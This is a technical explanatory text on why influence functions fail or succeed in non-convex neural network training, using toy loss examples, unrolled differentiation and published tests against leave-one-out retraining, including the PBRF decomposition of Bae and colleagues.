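The loss curve has one minimum near $t = -1$ and another near $t = 1$, with a hump between them, and $h$ tilts the curve slightly towards one side. Suppose one training example contributes $-0.02t$ to the loss, so $h$ is 0.01 with the example and −0.01 without it.

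Gradient descent starts at $t = 0$, where the slope is $-h$. With the example, the slope is negative, so $t$ increases and ends at 1.005. Without it, $t$ decreases and ends at −1.005. Removing the example therefore changes the result by −2.01.

The second derivative of the loss is $3t^2 - 1$, or about 2.03 at the minimum on the right, so the influence formula predicts that $t$ changes by about 0.49 for each unit of $h$. For a change of −0.02 in $h$, it predicts a change of −0.01 in $t$, which is about 200 times too small.

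The influence formula does correctly predict the result of a warm start. If training continues from 1.005 without the example, it ends at 0.995, a change of −0.01. The formula describes how the right-hand minimum moves, but not whether a new run would reach that minimum. Checking the final parameters would not reveal this problem, because the gradient there is zero and the curvature is clearly positive.

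Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same distinction to correct what they call a common misconception, that influence functions apply only to convex losses. The classical formula holds at any strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian, where it gives the movement of that one minimum.

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee that a network will return to the same minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give two reasons. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change to the data can send the run into a different region. And if the batch size is fixed, removing one example can shift the steps at which other examples appear, so the two runs differ by more than the missing example.

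### Stopping before the minimum

The influence formula also gives a wrong answer for the loss with two minima when training stops early. Near $t = 0$, the run moves away from the hump at a speed roughly proportional to $h$, so $t$ is also roughly proportional to $h$. If training with $h = 0.01$ stops at $t = 0.1$, the derivative of the result with respect to $h$ is therefore about 10. The second derivative of the loss there is −0.97, so the influence formula gives −1.03, which has the wrong sign and is about a tenth of the correct size.

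If training continues with small steps, the true derivative rises to about 39 near where the curvature changes from negative to positive. It then falls to 0.49 at the minimum, where it finally agrees with the formula.

Training in stages can also leave the parameters away from the minimum that the influence formula assumes. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) consider a model trained on one dataset and then on another in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Applying the formula to the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets together, but the second stage may have undone part of the first.

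Suppose a model's single parameter $\theta$ is trained first to match the target 1 and then to match the target 3, until it reaches 3. Skipping the first stage would not change the result. However, at $\theta = 3$ the gradient of the first example's loss is 2 and the Hessian of the combined loss is 2, so the first example's influence is −1. The formula predicts that $\theta$ would rise to 4 without that example.

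### The derivative as a sum over training steps

There is another way to compute the derivative, which makes no assumption about where training ends. It differentiates the training steps themselves, and researchers call it unrolling. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent on the weighted loss makes the update

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta_k).$$

Let $r_k$ be the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to the weight $w_i$. Differentiating the update, with all weights equal to 1, gives

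$$r_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\,r_k - \eta \nabla \ell_i(\theta_k),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian at $\theta_k$. The last term is the direct effect of the weight on this step. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which the curvature shrinks or enlarges.

If the initial parameters don't depend on the data, then $r_0 = 0$. Applying the rule $K$ times gives

$$r_K = -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta H_{K-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{k+1})\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_k).$$

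Each term gives the effect of the example's gradient at one step, carried through all the later steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a formula of the same form for training on random batches. It uses the Hessian of each batch, and example $i$ contributes a gradient only at steps whose batch contains it.

If the losses are smooth enough, this derivative exists for any finite run, convex or not. It depends on the gradients and Hessians at every point the run visited, while the influence formula uses only the last one. The two agree if training stays at a minimum for a long time. The gradient and Hessian are then constant, and the sum becomes

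$$r_K = -\eta \sum_{m=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta H)^m\,\nabla \ell_i.$$

This is a geometric series in the matrix $I - \eta H$. The simplest way to evaluate it is to look at one direction at a time. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Hessian is the curvature along one of its principal directions. In that direction, the series multiplies the example's gradient by

$$\eta \sum_{m=0}^{K-1} (1 - \eta\lambda)^m = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^K}{\lambda}.$$

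If $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, the power shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, which leaves $1/\lambda$. If this holds in every direction, the sum tends to $H^{-1}$, which recovers the influence formula. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the conditions as a positive definite Hessian and a small enough step size.

The loss does not have to be quadratic. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows that, at a converged solution, differentiating through $k$ steps of gradient descent gives exactly the first $k$ terms of this series. Koh and Liang's stochastic estimation, described in the previous section, sums the same kind of series to avoid inverting the Hessian.

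With a step size of 0.1, the multipliers are:

| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Multiplier after 1,000 steps | Multiplier after 2,000 steps | $1/\lambda$, as in the influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 181 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | undefined |
| −0.01 | 172 | 638 | −100 |
| −0.1 | about 210,000 | about 4.4 billion | −10 |

The formula is correct only for the eigenvalue of 1. Where the loss is nearly flat, it gives the multiplier for unlimited training, which is ten times the true multiplier after 1,000 steps. In an exactly flat direction, the formula is undefined, and the true multiplier grows in proportion to the number of steps. Where the curvature is negative, the formula gives a fixed multiplier with the wrong sign, although the true one grows exponentially with the number of steps.

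The last two rows are idealised, because a real run would rarely stay at a point with negative curvature. It would move away and the curvature would change, as in the loss with two minima, where the derivative grew to about 39 and then shrank. In a large network, though, the derivative can keep growing for long enough to overflow the computer's number format, as happened in a language-model run discussed later.

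### Why convex training has a formula without the path

The curvature of a strongly convex loss is at least some fixed positive number in every direction at every point. With a suitable step size, each factor $I - \eta H_k$ then shrinks any vector to at most a fraction $\rho < 1$ of its length. A gradient from 100 steps ago keeps at most $\rho^{100}$ of its effect, which is about 0.00003 if $\rho$ is 0.9. The early part of the path therefore stops mattering, and the final point is enough to determine the derivative.

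Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, put a number on this. Let $\theta_*$ be the minimum and $r_*$ its derivative, which the influence formula gives. They prove that, from any starting point,

$$\|r_K - r_*\| \le \rho^K \|r_0 - r_*\| + K\rho^{K-1}\,\Gamma\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a constant that depends on how quickly the derivatives of the update change with the parameters. Both terms go to zero, but the factor $K$ means that the second can grow first. They call this initial growth the curse of unrolling, a name that goes back to *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022), an analysis of quadratic losses.

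When training stops before reaching the minimum, an example's weight can affect the result by changing how fast training approaches the minimum, even if it doesn't change where the minimum is. For a single example with target 1, weight $w$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, gradient descent from 0 with a step size of 0.1 reaches $1 - (1 - 0.1w)^K$ after $K$ steps. The derivative with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$ is $0.1K \times 0.9^{K-1}$, which rises from 0 to 0.39 after ten steps and falls to 0.0003 after a hundred.

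Whether 0.39 is an error depends on which derivative one wants. Mehmood and colleagues want the derivative of the minimum, and they show that leaving the early steps out of the calculation brings the estimate closer to it. Someone who stops training after ten steps wants 0.39, the derivative of the result they actually get.

In a deep network, the factors $I - \eta H_k$ may not shrink the effects of early steps, so those effects can persist or grow. The derivative of the run still exists, but no general formula gives it from the final parameters alone. The usual method works backwards through training and, as Bae and colleagues note, requires keeping the parameters from every step. The forward recursion for $r_k$ avoids this storage but has to run separately for each example or group to be removed.

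### Influence functions as a limit of long training

Influence functions can still describe non-convex training if the run is long enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the unrolled derivative approaches

$$-H^{+}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_*) + r_{\text{flat}},$$

where $\theta_*$ is now a local minimum that the run approaches. The matrix $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and gives zero in the flat ones. The other term, $r_{\text{flat}}$, lies entirely in the flat directions. It depends on the history of the run and may never settle. In generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, it is zero throughout.

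The proof does not require convexity, but it has other conditions. The gradients and Hessian must be bounded and must not change too abruptly. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The parameters and the derivative must stay bounded, and the training run must approach a local minimum, not a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to diverge at a saddle point.

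A further assumption is that the removed example's gradient has no component in a flat direction. Otherwise the derivative grows without limit, like the multiplier for an eigenvalue of 0 in the table. This assumption holds automatically if the flatness comes from a symmetry of the network that also leaves the example's loss unchanged. The nonzero eigenvalues at the minima must also stay above some fixed positive number, and gradient descent with very small steps must approach the minima quickly enough from anywhere nearby.

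Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the result on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolling were about 90% correlated, and they matched better with smaller step sizes. The flat directions hardly mattered in this test, because the measured output barely changed along them. The experiment only compares two ways of computing a derivative, so it does not show that either predicts the result of retraining.

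### Shifting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from the theorem that influence functions should match the distribution of retrained models rather than the outcome of one particular run. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models. Adding the predicted parameter change to each of several models trained on the full dataset then gives approximate draws from the distribution of models trained without the example.

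Their leave-one-out tests on the concrete data support this. When they compared individual models, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When they compared averages over hundreds of seeds, it approached 90%. (These predictions came from unrolling.)

Averaging also helped when Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose which CIFAR-10 images to remove from the training set of a vision transformer, a kind of image classifier. They discarded the 5,000 images whose removal was predicted to lower the validation loss the most. Test accuracy rose, and it rose more when they averaged the predictions over ten seeds than when they chose the images separately for each seed.

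The distributional account does not fully solve the problem of the loss with two minima. Suppose the starting point is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With $h = 0.01$, the 50.5% of runs that start above −0.01 end on the right. With $h = -0.01$, only 49.5% of runs end there. Changing $h$ from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore lowers the average end point by about 0.03, but influence predicts a drop of only 0.01.

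The missing 0.02 comes from the 1% of runs that switch minima, each of which moves by about 2. Influence correctly predicts the small movement of the other 99%. An influence estimate can therefore be accurate in almost every run and still give the wrong average effect, because a small change in how many runs reach each minimum can outweigh the movement of the minima.

In principle, unrolling can capture this effect in a finite run, because a run that starts very close to the boundary has an enormous derivative. As training gets longer, these starting points become so rare that a sample of seeds will probably miss them. In the tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, unrolling was the only method that captured how removing data changes the variance of the outputs.

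They give a separate argument based on a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. A noisy variant of stochastic gradient descent produces this distribution after long training. When nearly all the probability is at the lowest points of the loss, the influence formula gives the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one. The argument assumes that the removed example has the same loss at all these lowest points. The loss with two minima breaks this assumption at $h = 0$, where both minima are equally low but an example that contributes $-0.02t$ has a loss of −0.02 at one and 0.02 at the other.

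### Measured Hessians of trained networks

Researchers have measured the eigenvalues of many trained networks, and the results resemble the lower rows of the table. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed exact Hessians for small networks. In one experiment, two eigenvalues were well separated from a dense cluster around zero, and making the network larger added eigenvalues only to the cluster.

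Larger networks show the same pattern. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) estimated the eigenvalues of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, after training on about 50,000 images. A great many were at or near zero, which the paper attributes to the small number of examples relative to parameters. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) found roughly as many large eigenvalues as classes. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of epochs (passes through the data) with a carefully tuned learning rate.

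*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that the Hessian's small eigenvalues together account for a substantial part of its total size. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) derives the pattern of a few large eigenvalues and many near zero by treating the network as a slightly altered version of a highly symmetric one. It applies this analysis to transformers as well as simpler networks.

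These measurements cast doubt on the limit theorem's assumption that every eigenvalue is either exactly zero or clearly positive. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the eigenvalues of a trained model's Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, fall off exponentially. Such a smooth decline has no obvious cutoff between flat and curved directions.

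In practice, someone has to choose a cut-off below which eigenvalues count as zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues set it at one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. A direction just above this cut-off gets a multiplier nearly 10,000 times as large as that of the most curved direction, while a direction just below it is ignored. They also included the curvature of the training penalty on large parameters, and noted that without it the Hessian generally has some negative eigenvalues even after training has converged.

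### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessians in the small examples have at most four entries, so none of the errors there come from limits on memory or computation. For real networks, the size of the Hessian is an additional problem. A laptop can store the 61 million entries for the logistic regression on MNIST. For a network with ten million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and a standard inversion would take on the order of $10^{21}$ operations.

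*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix, then approximates that matrix because it is also too large to store. A more efficient way to invert the Hessian would not make a model retrained from scratch reach the same minimum as the original.

Both problems affect the methods that avoid forming the Hessian. The conjugate gradient method minimizes a quadratic function, which has no minimum if its curvature is negative in any direction. Stochastic estimation also fails in this case. With a curvature of −0.1 and $v = 1$, the correct solution is −10, but the successive estimates are 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on, growing without limit.

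## Small neural networks: tests against leave-one-out retraining

### Damping and the 2017 test

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. They kept the network and dataset small because they had to retrain many times. The network had not reached a minimum after 500,000 iterations, since another 500,000, each using the whole training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was also not positive definite, so neither condition for the influence formula held.

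They dealt with the curvature by damping, which means adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. The studies in this section average the loss over the $n$ training examples, so removing example $i$ subtracts $1/n$ of its loss. The damped prediction for the resulting change in the parameters is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Damping raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue, the matrix becomes positive definite, and the conjugate gradient method works again.

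Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$. The multipliers for eigenvalues of 1, 0.001 and 0 are then 0.99, 91 and 100, close to the 1, 95 and 100 from unrolling 1,000 training steps of size 0.1. In flat and upward-curving directions, damping therefore acts much like stopping training after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Koh and Liang took the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image. They removed each in turn and trained for 30,000 more steps from the trained parameters. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

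This warm start favours the method because the experiment doesn't test whether a new run would reach the same minimum. The retraining was also only 6% as long as the original training, which limits how far the parameters can drift. The 100 images had the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to detect above the noise of retraining.

The unfinished training need not have lowered the correlation much. If $g$ is the gradient that remains when training stops, a Newton step taken after removing example $i$ changes the parameters by approximately

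$$-H^{-1}g + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The term $-H^{-1}g$ is the effect of finishing the training, and it is the same whichever example is left out. To first order, it adds the same constant to every change in the loss on a given test image, which doesn't affect the correlation.

### Depth, width and weight decay

A test on one small network cannot establish how far the result generalises. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the test on networks ranging from a handful of parameters to 25.5 million. Like Koh and Liang, they started retraining from the trained parameters.

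Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. Networks for this task are small enough that the Hessian can be computed exactly. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and compared predicted with actual effects for the most influential sixth of the training set. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the predicted parameter changes were much further from the actual ones.

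Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered their rank correlation with retraining from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell considerably in a network with eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, which Basu and colleagues offered as a partial explanation. Replacing the exact calculation with stochastic estimation made only a small difference, so errors in estimating the inverse Hessian were not the main cause.

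They then repeated Koh and Liang's test with a similar convolutional network. For the 100 most influential training images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. The correlation was much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of influence, whose effects are smaller. Without weight decay, the predictions were poor for both groups.

For the larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues used the 40 most influential training images and two test images, the ones with the highest and median loss. The table gives the rank correlations. LeNet is an early convolutional network, with about 44,000 parameters in this version, and the VGG and ResNet models are much deeper.

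| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
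| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation falls steeply from the smallest network to the largest. The results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 all had higher correlations without weight decay, which contradicts the simple advice to regularise. Basu and colleagues suggested that each architecture may need its own amount of weight decay. They attributed the higher correlations on CIFAR-10 to the networks having less spare capacity for that harder task.

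The largest test used a ResNet50 and ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test images. Basu and colleagues then checked the retraining by continuing for two more epochs with no images removed. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can hide the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million. The ImageNet result is weak evidence against influence functions because the retraining results used for comparison were unreliable. Basu and colleagues recommended removing groups of images rather than single ones.

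### Objections to the retraining test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the test might be at fault rather than the estimates. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initial parameters and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation. They attributed the earlier trend to too few repetitions. Regularisation still helped, and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each parameter instead of one value, gave the best results.

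However, unlike the original experiment, theirs retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters, which could hide the effect of depth. When the other layers of an ordinary classifier are frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so the problem is convex however many layers lie beneath it. They also removed the training examples with the highest loss rather than those with the greatest influence.

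On larger datasets, their results agreed with those of Basu and colleagues. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the rank correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. It dropped sharply for networks with more parameters, even though all of them were regularised.

Epifano and colleagues objected to retraining from the trained parameters because of what they saw in the loss curves. On Iris, the loss on the test flower settled smoothly during retraining. On MNIST it jumped, which they took to mean that the optimiser had left the minimum where it started. The measured change would then include the effect of that move as well as the effect of removing one image, which is tiny in a dataset of 60,000.

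They also objected to the Spearman correlation. They showed two experiments with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predicted changes closely followed the actual ones except in scale, and in the other, the two differed substantially. The criticism is fair, but it shows that a high rank correlation can overstate accuracy, so it does not explain the low scores of large networks.

Basu and colleagues had anticipated the criticism of the warm start and compared warm-started retraining with retraining from scratch. They reported small differences in the parameters and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Epifano and colleagues replied that nobody had shown this for large datasets, but acknowledged that they had not found exactly where or why the procedure fails. Their objections make the low correlations harder to interpret, but are not evidence that the influence estimates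 for large networks are correct.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

In 2022, Bae and colleagues asked what quantity the damped formula approximates, then measured how far that quantity is from the result of retraining. Their version of the formula replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

To see how this matrix arises, write $y = f(\theta, x)$ for the network's outputs and $L(y, t)$ for the loss when the target is $t$. By the chain rule, the Hessian of one example's loss has two parts:

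$$\nabla^2_\theta L = J^{\top} H_y J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k.$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_y$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The sum over $k$ contains the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ omits that sum and averages $J^{\top}H_yJ$ over the training examples.

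Common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are convex in the outputs, even though they are not convex in the parameters. For any direction $v$, the product $v^{\top}J^{\top}H_yJv$ is then equal to $(Jv)^{\top}H_y(Jv)$, which cannot be negative. So $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. It can still have zero eigenvalues, which is why the formula also needs damping:

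$$\theta_{\text{predicted}} = \theta^s + \frac{1}{n}(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^s),$$

where $\theta^s$ is the point at which training stopped.

For example, take a network with the single output $\theta^2$, a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss. At $\theta = 0.5$ the second derivative of the loss is −0.5. The Gauss-Newton part is $(2\theta)^2 = 1$, and the omitted part is twice the prediction error, or −1.5. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix agree when the model fits every example exactly, and also when the outputs are linear in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression.

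### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between retraining from scratch and the damped formula into several terms. They connect the two through a series of intermediate procedures, and each step from one procedure to the next contributes a term.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the result of retraining from scratch and the result of continuing from the trained parameters. It is zero for a strongly convex loss trained to its minimum, but can be large when the loss has many minima, as in the earlier model with two training examples.

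The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty that ordinary retraining lacks. Adding $\lambda I$ to the curvature is equivalent to adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$ to the retraining loss, which pulls the parameters towards their current values, $\theta^s$.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Continuing to train without the example changes the parameters partly because the example is missing and partly because training lasts longer. To isolate the effect of the missing example, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that is already at its minimum at $\theta^s$. Minimising this new loss with the example removed gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

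The linearisation error, described earlier as an extrapolation error, is the difference between the PBRF and its linear approximation. The solver error comes from computing that approximation inexactly. For example, stochastic estimation stops after a finite number of terms, which acts like extra damping.

### The objective behind the PBRF

The replacement loss is built from the Bregman divergence, which measures how far new outputs $y$ are from the present outputs $y^s$:

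$$D(y, y^s) = L(y,t) - L(y^s,t) - \nabla_y L(y^s,t)^{\top}(y - y^s).$$

This divergence is the loss minus its tangent at $y^s$. It is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, and it is zero at $y = y^s$. When the loss is half the squared error, the divergence simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the target. Minimising it is therefore like training the model with its own current predictions as the targets.

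For an example with loss $\ell_i$, the PBRF is the value of $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j), f(\theta^s,x_j)\big) - \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

The divergence keeps the predictions on the training set close to their original values. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing it completely. The last term is the damping penalty.

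The damped formula follows from the same argument as in the convex case. At $\epsilon = 0$ only the divergence and the penalty remain, and both are at their lowest value, zero, when $\theta = \theta^s$. The trained parameters are therefore a minimum of the new objective, wherever training stopped. As $\epsilon$ changes, the gradient at the moving minimum stays zero. Differentiating this condition gives

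$$K\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla \ell_i(\theta^s) = 0,$$

where $K$ is the Hessian of the objective at $\theta^s$ and $\epsilon = 0$. The penalty contributes $\lambda I$ to $K$. The divergence contributes exactly $G$, because its slope with respect to the outputs is zero at $y^s$, so the sum over $k$ in the chain rule disappears. The derivative is therefore

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^s),$$

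and multiplying it by $1/n$ gives the predicted parameter change. For the PBRF, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact curvature at the starting point, not a substitute for it. Bae and colleagues obtain the same formula by making the network linear and the loss quadratic in the objective, then solving it directly.

### How large the five terms were

Bae and colleagues trained each network on the full dataset and selected 20 training examples at random. For each example, they ran every procedure in the series and measured the average distance between the resulting outputs on the training set.

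| Term | Procedures compared |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training from the initial parameters for 150% of the original epochs, and continuing from the trained parameters for 50% |
| Proximity gap | Continuing without and with the penalty from damping |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing on the original loss with the penalty, and minimising the PBRF objective |
| Linearisation error | Minimising the PBRF objective, and minimising its linearised version |
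| Solver error | Minimising the linearised version, and computing influence by stochastic estimation |

All runs left out the selected example. The run from the initial parameters also used the original data order for as long as the original training lasted, which reduced the noise from random batches.

The tasks ranged from logistic regression on medical data to a small transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The next table shows some of the results. An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. Distances are comparable within a row but not between tasks, because the outputs have different scales.

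| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
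| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every neural network, the linearisation and solver errors were much smaller than at least one of the three gaps, and usually much smaller than all three. The proximity gap was tiny for AlexNet and most of the two-layer networks, but in other models it was about as large as the other gaps. The non-convergence gap was the largest term for the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs.

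Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a small MNIST network. More weight decay reduced the overall mismatch, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong effect of depth. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so the formula approximated the PBRF better, but the PBRF was further from ordinary retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

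Distances alone could make the formula look more accurate than it is. If removing one example barely changes the PBRF, even an estimate of no change would have a small error. The correlations between changes in test loss are better evidence because they show whether the formula distinguishes one removal from another. The table gives the rank correlations between influence estimates and each alternative on MNIST.

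| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates do match the PBRF, though for LeNet the match is clearer in the ordinary correlation (0.93) than in the rank correlation. All five results for retraining from scratch are consistent with no relationship, because with only 20 removals, unrelated quantities would often have rank correlations between −0.45 and 0.45.

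These warm-start correlations are far below the 0.86 that Koh and Liang reported, but the tests differ in difficulty. Koh and Liang removed the most influential images and retrained for 6% of the original time. Bae and colleagues removed random images, most of which have small effects, and continued training for 50% of the original time. The drop that Basu and colleagues saw at the 30th percentile of influence also suggests that small effects are harder to predict.

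### How much of the difference is longer training?

Bae and colleagues regard the non-convergence gap as a flaw in retraining, not in influence functions. If further training would have changed the model anyway, that change is not an effect of removing the example. They argue that influence estimates can be more useful than leave-one-out retraining in this respect.

They tested this by continuing training twice, once with the full dataset and once without the example, and adding the difference between the two results to the trained parameters. The rank correlation with influence estimates, which used the full Hessian with damping, rose on all four datasets. It went from 0.37 to 0.61 for concrete strength, from 0.57 to 0.75 on another regression task, from −0.14 to 0.53 on MNIST and from 0.24 to 0.52 on Fashion-MNIST. Longer training therefore explains a substantial part of the mismatch between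 influence estimates and retraining from a warm start. It must have affected some comparisons more than others, since shifting them all equally would not have lowered the correlation.

Fitting a single number $\theta$ to 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows what this reply does and does not settle. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, and gradient descent starts at 0 but stops at $\theta = 3$, before reaching the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2.

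| Procedure | Change in $\theta$ from 3 |
|---|---|
| Continue without the 10 until reaching 2 | −1 |
| Continue with all four numbers until reaching 4 | +1 |
| Difference between the two continued runs | −2 |
| PBRF without damping | −2.33 |
| Influence formula at $\theta = 3$ | −1.75 |
| Start again from 0 without the 10, for the original number of steps | −1.5 |

Continuing without the 10 gives a change of only −1 because the extra training adds 1 to an effect of −2. Here Bae and colleagues are right that the warm start measures the wrong thing, and the influence formula is closer to −2. (The formula differs from the PBRF because of leverage. The 10 contributes a quarter of the curvature, and −1.75 divided by 0.75 is −2.33.)

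The last row, however, involves no extra training. The original run covered three quarters of the distance from 0 to the mean, so a new run of the same length without the 10 would cover three quarters of the distance from 0 to 2, ending at 1.5. A developer who wants to know what the same training procedure would have produced without the 10 needs this number, which neither the PBRF nor the difference between the two continued runs provides.

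The reply therefore applies to retraining that lasts longer than the original run. When Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch, they also trained for 50% longer, to match the total length of the continued runs, so extra training affected those comparisons too. Retraining from scratch for the original number of epochs would avoid the extra training, but it could still end at a different minimum.

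### An accurate answer to another question

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. This is partly true by construction, because they designed the objective so that the damped formula is its derivative, and one could design such an objective for many formulas. The experiments also show that the linear approximation remains accurate when the whole example is removed, and that stochastic estimation computes it well enough, neither of which was guaranteed for a non-convex network.

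How useful this makes influence functions depends on how useful the PBRF is. The PBRF describes how the current model would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same. This is a sensible measure for finding mislabelled examples. If a network can get an example wrong only by changing a great deal, or if its loss on the example rises steeply when the example's weight is removed, the label is worth checking.

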